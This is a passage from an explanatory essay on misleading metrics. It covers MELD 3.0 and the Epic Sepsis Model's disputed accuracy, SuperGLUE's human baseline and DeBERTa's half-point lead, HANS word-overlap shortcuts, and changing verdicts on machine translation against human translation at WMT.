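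The correction came from Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*. They started from MELD-Na, a version that already included blood sodium, and added the patient's sex and albumin, a protein made by the liver. They also lowered the creatinine cap from 4 to 3. For a patient whose sodium is at least 137 and albumin at least 3.5, the extra laboratory terms drop out and the formula becomes

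MELD 3.0 = 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 6 + 1.33 if female

With the original laboratory values, a man still scores 22, and a woman scores 24 (23.5 before rounding). If her creatinine is 1.2 instead, she scores 21. In this example, the 1.33 points offset only about half of what she loses through her lower creatinine.

MELD 3.0 is only slightly more accurate overall than MELD-Na. Kim and colleagues report an AUC of 0.869 for predicting death within 90 days, up from 0.862. If each patient who died is paired with one who survived, MELD 3.0 ranks about seven more pairs correctly out of every thousand. In a simulation of the national waiting list, it reduced deaths from 7,850 to 7,788, or by less than 1%. The stronger argument for the change is that it treats women more fairly. The United States adopted MELD 3.0 in 2023.

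The score is less precise for an individual patient than the formula's decimals suggest. Merck Manuals' *MELD Scores and Mortality* gives three-month death rates of 4.7% to 20% for scores from 20 to 29. The score is accurate enough to help order a queue, but much less useful for telling one patient what to expect.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A score can do well in its maker's tests and badly elsewhere. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. The original version, a penalised logistic regression, converted a weighted sum of data from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

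In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that they used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all those who had it.

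The figure of eight also favours the score, because it assumes that staff check each patient only once. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* gives the other extreme. If clinicians re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients to find one.

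According to Jercich, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases and would then miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which covers every threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument because an alert might help them. But the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 38 for each of these patients, and the study doesn't show that an earlier alert would have changed their outcomes.

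A study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina found that Epic's model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. The study compared periods before and after the hospital switched on the alerts, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the difference.

Much of the disagreement over accuracy was about what counted as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected to defining sepsis by billing codes alone. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then showed how much the timing mattered by taking 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changing only which scores they counted.

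| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most for an early warning, and its AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after the diagnosis, so it is of little use to a doctor who wants a warning. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Some of the drop may also occur because patients' records contain less information early in a stay.

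Michigan's result was not unique. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, although the results varied widely between hospitals.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems that had each tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics,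 a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). The first version had failed this test most badly, and the second did much better on it.

Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of the first hour of their hospital stay, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. An early-warning system can't help them, however accurate it is for the rest.

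False alarms remained common too. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, mostly because sepsis is rare. If 35 of 1,000 patients develop it, the model catches 21 of them, but if it also flags 6% of the other 965, that adds 58 false alarms. The site with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a smaller share of correct alerts than a site with an AUC of 0.85 (20% against 26%) because sepsis was less common at the first site. A hospital that chose between models on AUC alone could easily misjudge how much extra work its nurses would have.

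Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another way the choice of calculation can make the model look better. They tested the revised version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The usual method, which uses only the highest relevant score from each stay, gave an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they instead assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

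Part of the explanation is that patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost a week for patients with sepsis. The usual method also ignores false alarms that come more than eight hours before sepsis begins. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare staff repeated alerts, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

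Other results are better. Tuttle and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi that found a per-patient AUC of 0.90 in 35,076 emergency department encounters. In the four-system study, individual scores predicted sepsis within four hours with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.86. Local tuning may account for much of the difference from Boston, which would support part of Epic's 2021 reply. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a locally trained version, tested on 198,494 encounters, still varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

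By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. The revised model is clearly better at picking out patients who will develop sepsis. Whether its alerts save lives is still unknown, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths.

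## SuperGLUE: language models pass the human baseline

Researchers can't check whether a computer has understood a sentence the way a hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient. In the late 2010s, they therefore gave language models collections of short exercises and compared their results with people's. Two of these collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, combined each model's results into a single score, and by January 2021 models had passed the human baseline on both.

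### Two sets of tasks and a plain average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks on English sentences. They include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Several tasks test natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. A task with two measures, such as accuracy and F1 (which accounts for both false alarms and misses), contributes the average of the two.

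The best GLUE score was 70.0 at launch and had risen to 83.9 by May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human baseline of 87.1. By early July, a model had reached 88.4.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE. They received about 30 proposals and chose eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. They rejected several tasks on which BERT, a leading language model of the time, already matched or beat their human annotators. On one paraphrase test, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. Rejecting these tasks made sense for a benchmark that needed room for progress, but it also means that the initial gap, 89.8 for people against 71.5 for the best BERT version, came partly from the choice of tasks.

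Microsoft's DeBERTa closed that gap in about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. By 6 January 2021, an ensemble, which combines several trained models, had reached 90.3. Google's T5 + Meena was at 90.2, and VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* named the two as the first to pass the human baseline.

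| Task | What it asks | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CommitmentBank | Judge whether a speaker believes a statement | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier of two causes or effects | 100 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each possible answer to a question true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 91.5 | 94.3 |
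| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

DeBERTa outscored people on only three of the eight tasks. Its leads on those three add up to 13.3 points, and its deficits on the other five add up to 9.3. The difference of 4 points, averaged over eight tasks, gives its winning margin of half a point. MultiRC alone accounted for 9.1 of the 13.3 points, and without that task people would have won 93.1 to 92.3.

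*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) put people back in first place after replacing the plain average with a geometric mean, which penalises low scores, or a harmonic mean, which penalises them even more. It also included two diagnostic sets that SuperGLUE reports separately from its main score, one of hand-edited inference problems and one that checks for gender bias. Adding these sets changed the winner, since with them people win even on a plain average, 89.4 to 88.3. On the original eight tasks, a geometric mean would have increased DeBERTa's lead to about 0.8 points, because the lowest score in the table is the people's 66.9 on MultiRC.

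### Who the humans were

Both human baselines came mostly from crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Workers needed to get at least 65% right to continue, but this only checked effort, since they could look at the correct answers and then change their own. Five workers then answered each test item, on up to 500 items per task, and the human score was based on their majority answers rather than on any one person's.

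The models trained on far more examples than the crowdworkers did. BERT learned the Quora task from 364,000 labelled examples and scored 89.3%, while the crowdworkers scored 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so BERT's advantage probably came partly from learning the labellers' criteria. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 examples, its accuracy fell to 75.4%, below the crowdworkers'.

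Experts could also do better than crowdworkers. On the grammar task, where 0 is uninformed guessing and 100 is perfect, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, compared with 66.4 for the GLUE crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman acknowledged this, calling their baseline a "conservative estimate" in their paper's title.

The SuperGLUE baseline was less uniform, because Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and collected those for the other four themselves. The 2023 paper *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), by Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, later compared how each score was obtained.

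| Task | People | Test items they answered | Test items for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 100 | 3,245 |
| CommitmentBank | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 100 | 250 |
| COPA | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 100 | 500 |
| WSC | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 146 | 146 |
| RTE | Crowdworkers, majority of five | 500 | 3,000 |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers, majority vote | 166 | 166 |
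| WiC | Annotators scored one by one, then averaged | 300 | 1,400 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For the first four tasks, workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the test. The RTE score comes from GLUE, which set a lower bar for workers. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks the SuperGLUE team ran itself. The records also conflict on which data the MultiRC human score covers. Tedeschi and colleagues list the full test set, while Wang and colleagues note that the score comes from a smaller, earlier release.

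### Three tasks in numbers

On BoolQ, people got 89 of 100 questions right. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or 3.1 points, so testing people the same way on all 3,245 questions could plausibly have given anything from 83% to 95%. DeBERTa's 90.4% is near the middle of that range. A similar rough calculation for all eight tasks gives the human average a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is more than DeBERTa's lead.

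On WiC, the problem is that the human baseline of 80% is an average of the annotators' individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. Most other tasks used a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. A human score of 84% on WiC would have been enough to tie the model on the benchmark as a whole.

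But people's mistakes on WiC are not independent. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. They voted 18 to 7 that "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the official answer is that the meanings differ. Six items are too few to estimate what a majority vote would have scored on WiC, but it would not have helped on items like those three.

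MultiRC, the task that decided the result, has errors in its answer key. In one question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Half of the MultiRC score depends on getting every answer to a question right, which is impossible on this question for anyone who gives both phrases the same answer. People got full marks on 51.9% of questions and DeBERTa on 63.7%.

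Random errors in the answer key should lower human and model scores about equally. Errors favour models only if they follow a pattern that a model can learn from the training examples. There is some evidence of this from GLUE. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, but BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5, as expected if unclear items had lowered the human score more than BERT's. However, items on which five people agree are also likely to be easy for people, so the comparison favours them.

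Some of the other complaints are weaker. Tedeschi and colleagues object that CommitmentBank usually labels a statement after "I don't think" as false, although not believing something doesn't make it untrue. But the task is to judge what the speaker believes, so the label is often reasonable. They also suggest that low pay could explain part of DeBERTa's lead on ReCoRD, which is plausible but untested. They conclude, with suitable caution, that they found no real evidence that the models were superhuman and couldn't show that people were still better either.

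### Right answers from word overlap

Even a fairer human baseline would not show how the models got their answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied this for natural language inference. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words.

A model could get the first pair right without working out who paid whom, by answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. With this shortcut, it would get the second pair wrong.

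This shortcut usually worked on the training data. MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, has about 393,000 training examples. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these, so the shortcut was right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation in the first sentence that was missing from the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with another shortcut, without learning to use word order.

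McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Relying on word overlap, or a narrower version of the same shortcut, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including a small version of BERT that scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the shortcut works, but they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where it fails, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

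Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, so unlike the models, they probably weren't using the shortcut. The 21-point gap between the two groups suggests that a "human performance" score based on crowdworkers may be well below what experts can achieve.

McCoy and colleagues largely fixed the failure by adding 30,000 new HANS-style examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, but BERT's score on the ordinary MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A version of BERT that ignored who did what had therefore scored nearly as well on MNLI as one that mostly took it into account.

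The fix was only partial. In a further experiment, BERT's training data included passive sentences only where the second sentence did not follow from the first. BERT then scored 0% on passives where the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned to answer "no" to every passive. But it did well on some other unfamiliar sentence types and improved on a separate test with different vocabulary, which suggests that at least part of what it learned was more general than the templates.

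HANS is good evidence about BERT in 2019, but it does not show that DeBERTa relied on word overlap two years later. SuperGLUE's own inference diagnostic is more direct evidence. Its sentences were edited by hand to limit superficial cues, and a classifier that saw only the second sentence did little better than chance. People scored 76.6 on it and DeBERTa 66.7, so DeBERTa was still clearly behind on the problems hardest to solve by shortcut. The diagnostic didn't count towards the SuperGLUE score.

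### January 2021 and after

Much of this was already public when DeBERTa passed the baseline. The task scores were on the leaderboard, and the papers on HANS and the GLUE baseline were more than a year old. Microsoft announced that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance", but He and colleagues wrote that it was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. They pointed out that people can take on a new task with few or no examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also warned that leading on the average did not mean leading on every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might need to be replaced.

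Readers at the time could reasonably have concluded that DeBERTa, after training on each task, did about as well overall as small groups of crowdworkers with little practice. Its half-point lead over the human baseline added almost nothing to that conclusion. The rise in the overall score from 71.5 to 90.3 was much better evidence of progress, because errors in the human baseline can't explain it. On WSC, DeBERTa scored 95.9, while BERT had scored 64.3, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

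Later work showed more clearly how much the score depended on training for the test. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), the largest DeBERTa averaged 68.4 when given only a few examples of each task, more than 20 points below its result with full training. Crowdworkers had also seen only a few examples, although they had a lifetime of experience with English.

This also explains why SuperGLUE was a poor guide to which models would matter most. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had not trained on the tasks, scored about 71, according to slides from the *DeBERTa* conference presentation. ChatGPT, released in late 2022 and built on GPT-3's successors, also trailed the specialised systems. Tedeschi and colleagues cite scores of 86.8 on BoolQ, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA, all without task-specific training. The COPA score is barely above guessing, and may owe more to how the testers posed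 the questions than to any difficulty reasoning about cause and effect. Yet ChatGPT could draft a letter or explain a contract clause on request, while the DeBERTa that topped the leaderboard had been trained separately for each kind of task.

Language models have improved greatly since then. They hold long conversations, follow detailed instructions and answer questions about book-length documents, usually with no training on the specific task. People who took the 2021 result as a sign that machines would soon handle English about as well as humans were largely right. But the lead over the baseline was weak evidence for that belief, because it would have been just as reasonable if DeBERTa had finished half a point behind.

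By 2023 the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE, but none of the five best systems had matched the human score of 80% on WiC. All five scored between 77.1% and 77.7%, and this tight clustering suggests that doubtful labels limited scores to well below 100%. One of the five scored −0.4 on the inference diagnostic, about what a system would get by always giving the same answer. Its developers probably hadn't tried to do well on the diagnostic, since it doesn't affect a system's rank. Researchers can still use SuperGLUE to compare smaller or older models, but it can no longer separate the best ones.

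## Machine translation: the verdict changes with the judge

Translation has no answer key like SuperGLUE's, because a sentence can have many correct translations. Researchers therefore ask people to rate translations, and they usually average the ratings to get a system's score. The score depends on who the raters are, how much text they see and what question they answer. In 2018, changing these conditions turned a tie between machine and human translation into a human win.

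### Microsoft's 2018 parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Hassan and colleagues used news texts from the 2017 contest of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers then standardised the ratings so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally.

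| Translation | Average rating | Standardised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New translation by professionals | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |

The study defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's ratings and those of the human translation. That doesn't prove the two are equal, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. This study was not especially small, with at least 1,827 ratings per translation. If the ratings were independent, it could have detected a gap of roughly 0.07 standard deviations. The observed gap was 0.017.

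The ratings weren't fully independent, since they came from three rounds on the same sentences with almost the same workers. But three more rounds on other sentences also found no significant difference between Microsoft's systems and the new human translation. The result was fairly solid for the question the crowdworkers had answered.

WMT supplies a human translation, called the reference, with each test set. Hassan and colleagues knew that the reference for this test set contained errors, and they commissioned a better translation, which scored more than 6 points higher. They could have claimed a 7-point win over the reference, but they reported a tie with the new translation, which was a much fairer comparison.

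### Whole documents and original Chinese

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether they preferred Microsoft's output or the new human translation. The translators compared either single sentences or whole articles, and judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right) separately from fluency (whether the English reads well).

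| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Professionals rating adequacy had no significant preference when they saw single sentences, much like Microsoft's crowdworkers, but significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. Although each row is based on only about 200 judgements, context seems to have mattered, because the raters were professionals in both conditions.

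The likely reason is that some errors don't show up in a single sentence. Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a translator may need the previous sentence to choose between "he" and "she". A system that translates each sentence separately can also give a company two names in one article, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

The parity claim also left out fluency, on which people were ahead. Professionals judging fluency preferred the human translation even on single sentences, by 51% to 32%. Microsoft had asked its raters to score only meaning, so awkward English had little effect on the system's score as long as the meaning was clear.

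Antonio Toral and colleagues found another weakness the same year. About half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally English sentences that people had translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original wording, which probably makes it easier for a machine to turn back into English. Raters significantly preferred the human translation of sentences originally written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference on the rest. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and separated human from machine output more clearly.

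Both re-evaluations therefore undid the parity claim, though for partly different reasons. Replacing crowdworkers with professionals did not by itself change the verdict on adequacy, as the first row of the table shows, but giving the professionals the whole document did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) later advised researchers to use professional raters, whole documents and original source texts, and to judge fluency as well as adequacy.

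New claims soon followed from WMT's 2019 contest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-tested the results in three translation directions, using more context and more proficient raters. Only the claim of parity from English to German held up.

### Scoring errors with MQM

A slider gives a number without a reason. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, asks professional translators to mark each error, name its type and say whether it is major or minor. A formula then adds up the penalties. The version that WMT researchers have mostly used is

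penalty = 25N + 5M + m + 0.1p

where

- N is the number of passages so bad that they don't count as a translation;
- M is the number of other major errors;
- m is the number of minor errors, apart from punctuation;
- p is the number of minor punctuation errors.

The German sentence "Die Ministerin trat am Dienstag zurück, weil der Bericht fehlte" means "The minister resigned on Tuesday because the report was missing." If a system translates it as "The minister resigned on Thursday, because of the report was missing," the wrong day is a major error and adds 5 to the penalty. The stray "of" is a minor grammar error and adds 1, and the unnecessary comma adds 0.1, for a total of 6.1. A system's score is its average penalty over all the sentences or paragraphs tested. Lower is better, but WMT puts a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better.

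MQM is still a composite metric with chosen weights. One wrong day counts as much as five clumsy phrases, and a rater who marked the wrong day as a minor error would cut the penalty from 6.1 to 2.1. But another expert can check every deduction, which isn't possible with a slider rating of 69.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to re-score top entries from WMT's 2020 contest. The translators could see the whole document. For English to German, they compared three human translations with seven machine ones. The table shows the human translations and the two best systems.

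| Translation | Rank in WMT's original ratings | Rank in expert MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT (machine) | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |

The original ratings, which Freitag and colleagues attribute to crowdworkers, ranked two machine translations above one of the ordinary human translations, but the experts ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. The paraphrase, a human translation that a linguist had reworded as much as possible, moved the most. It rose from last place to third, perhaps because less expert raters had favored translations close to the German wording they expected.

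The best machine translation scored 1.27 points per segment worse than the best human translation, equivalent to about one extra major error in every four segments. From Chinese to English, the two human translations had penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine. Some automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd ratings did. So as late as 2020, a machine that seemed to rival human translators could still make noticeably more errors.

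### People lose ground at WMT

By 2024, the contest had adopted much of the critics' advice. Its test texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw several paragraphs in context. For most languages, they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a rater marks major and minor errors and then gives each passage a score from 0 to 100. ESA has no fixed penalty for each error, but raters choose the score right after looking closely for errors.

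*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human reference was in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs. The four exceptions included English to Chinese, English to Hindi and English to Ukrainian.

Human references look worse for the same year in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which ranks them by their MQM scores. None came first in the three 2024 language pairs it examined, whereas the reference had come first in five of six in 2022 and 2023. The two German references of 2024 ranked 6th and 9th of 19, and the Spanish one 8th of 15, yet WMT placed all three in its winning group. One reason is that WMT groups translations whose scores are too close to separate reliably, while a plain ranking orders them however small the gap. The Spanish results also came from different rating methods.

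*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human reference was in the winning group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. Thirteen of the 15 pairs used ESA.

| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
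| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowdworkers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowdworkers |
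| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowdworkers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowdworkers |

Professional translators rated the other two pairs with MQM. From Japanese to Chinese, the human reference won outright, with a penalty of 3.5 against 4.4 for the best system. From English to Korean, it had the lowest penalty but was statistically tied with two systems.

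Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall and matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15 language pairs. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, even the 0.2-point difference for Maasai. But Kocmi and colleagues describe the Maasai translations as largely unusable, and the human reference also scored below 10. Whatever the cause, Gemini's lead in Maasai is almost no evidence of how well it translates.

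The official scores combine several kinds of text, which for English sources were opinion articles, social media threads, speech from online videos and two chapters of an amateur story. The best systems usually did worst on speech, where many worked from an automatic transcript that contained errors. The top English-to-Estonian system, for example, scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction.

The high fiction scores don't show that machines have mastered literary translation. The organisers picked difficult texts for news, speech and social media, but didn't have enough stories to do the same for fiction. They also point out that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

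### How good were the human references?

WMT's references come from professional agencies, but the agencies vary, and nobody edits the translations as carefully as a published book or a sworn legal document. In the 2024 pairs that Kim and colleagues examined, raters marked at least one error in 42% of the German reference segments, 32% of the Chinese and 19% of the Spanish. Careful raters can find something to mark in most long texts, so these rates alone don't mean the references are bad. In 2022, the Chinese reference ranked first even though raters marked errors in 86% of its segments.

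Some references were weak. In 2024, the Hindi and Russian ones scored low on an automatic quality check. The Russian agency improved its translation, which then finished in the winning group. The Hindi agency insisted that its work was flawless, and its translation finished in the third group. A year later, a new Russian reference scored lowest of the 13 checked automatically, and human raters placed it well behind the best systems. A better translation might not have won, but the weakness of this one probably explains much of Gemini's 12.9-point lead in Russian.

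However, the automatic check can't replace human raters. It also gave a low score to the 2025 Icelandic reference, which experienced translators rated almost 10 points above the best machine.

The raters' background may matter as well. The human reference won or tied for first in five of the six 2025 pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. If the raters' background made no difference, a split this uneven would come up about once in 90 tries. The split fits what happened in 2018, but the two groups also cover different languages. Machines are probably weaker in Icelandic and Estonian because they have less text to learn from, which could explain part of the pattern.

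In a more direct check for Serbian, a machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-scored nine translations of 40 documents. The researcher had found that the official raters missed some non-existent words and marked some correct passages as errors. In the re-scoring, the human translation did somewhat better than in the official results, at about the level of GPT-4.1 and another leading system, but Gemini still clearly beat it on overall score and error rate.

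The researcher also marked passages that were unusually natural and idiomatic, which ordinary error counts ignore. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system, GemTrans, had the most at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors. Gemini still scored higher than the human translation after both got credit for good phrasing. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it is better evidence than the official Serbian score alone.

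### Which of the wins are real gains?

Metric artifacts are easiest to see in the automatic rankings. WMT uses an equally weighted composite of automatic metrics to choose which systems people will rate. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on this composite in every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it to score well on metrics closely related to two of those in the composite, and it fell behind other systems in most pairs when people rated the translations. For Egyptian Arabic, where it had ranked first on the composite, raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, as many systems did. Automatic metrics can easily miss that mistake.

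Gemini's wins are harder to dismiss. The human raters saw the surrounding text, the source texts were not themselves translations, and different groups of raters reached similar verdicts. The evaluation avoided the main weaknesses of Microsoft's 2018 comparison, except that many language pairs still used non-professional raters. For everyday text in pairs such as Czech to German and English to Serbian, the best systems of 2025 probably produced better translations than a typical agency. Newer systems have probably extended that lead.

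The human baseline is an agency's ordinary commissioned work. A machine that beats it is useful to a customer who would otherwise have bought that work, but the result doesn't show that the machine can beat an excellent translator who has time to revise. ESA and MQM scores are also judgements of the text. They come much closer to measuring what readers need than a count of matching words does, but they don't measure whether someone could follow a translated instruction or enjoyed a translated novel.

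Comparisons with people may become harder to interpret. In its plans for the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output, and said that many language pairs would have no human reference. A system that outscores a corrected reference has outscored a machine translation edited by a person, rather than the work of a translator alone. In Microsoft's 2018 study, the corrected machine translation scored slightly below the one that professionals had written from scratch.

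## Chip layout: a better score and a worse chip

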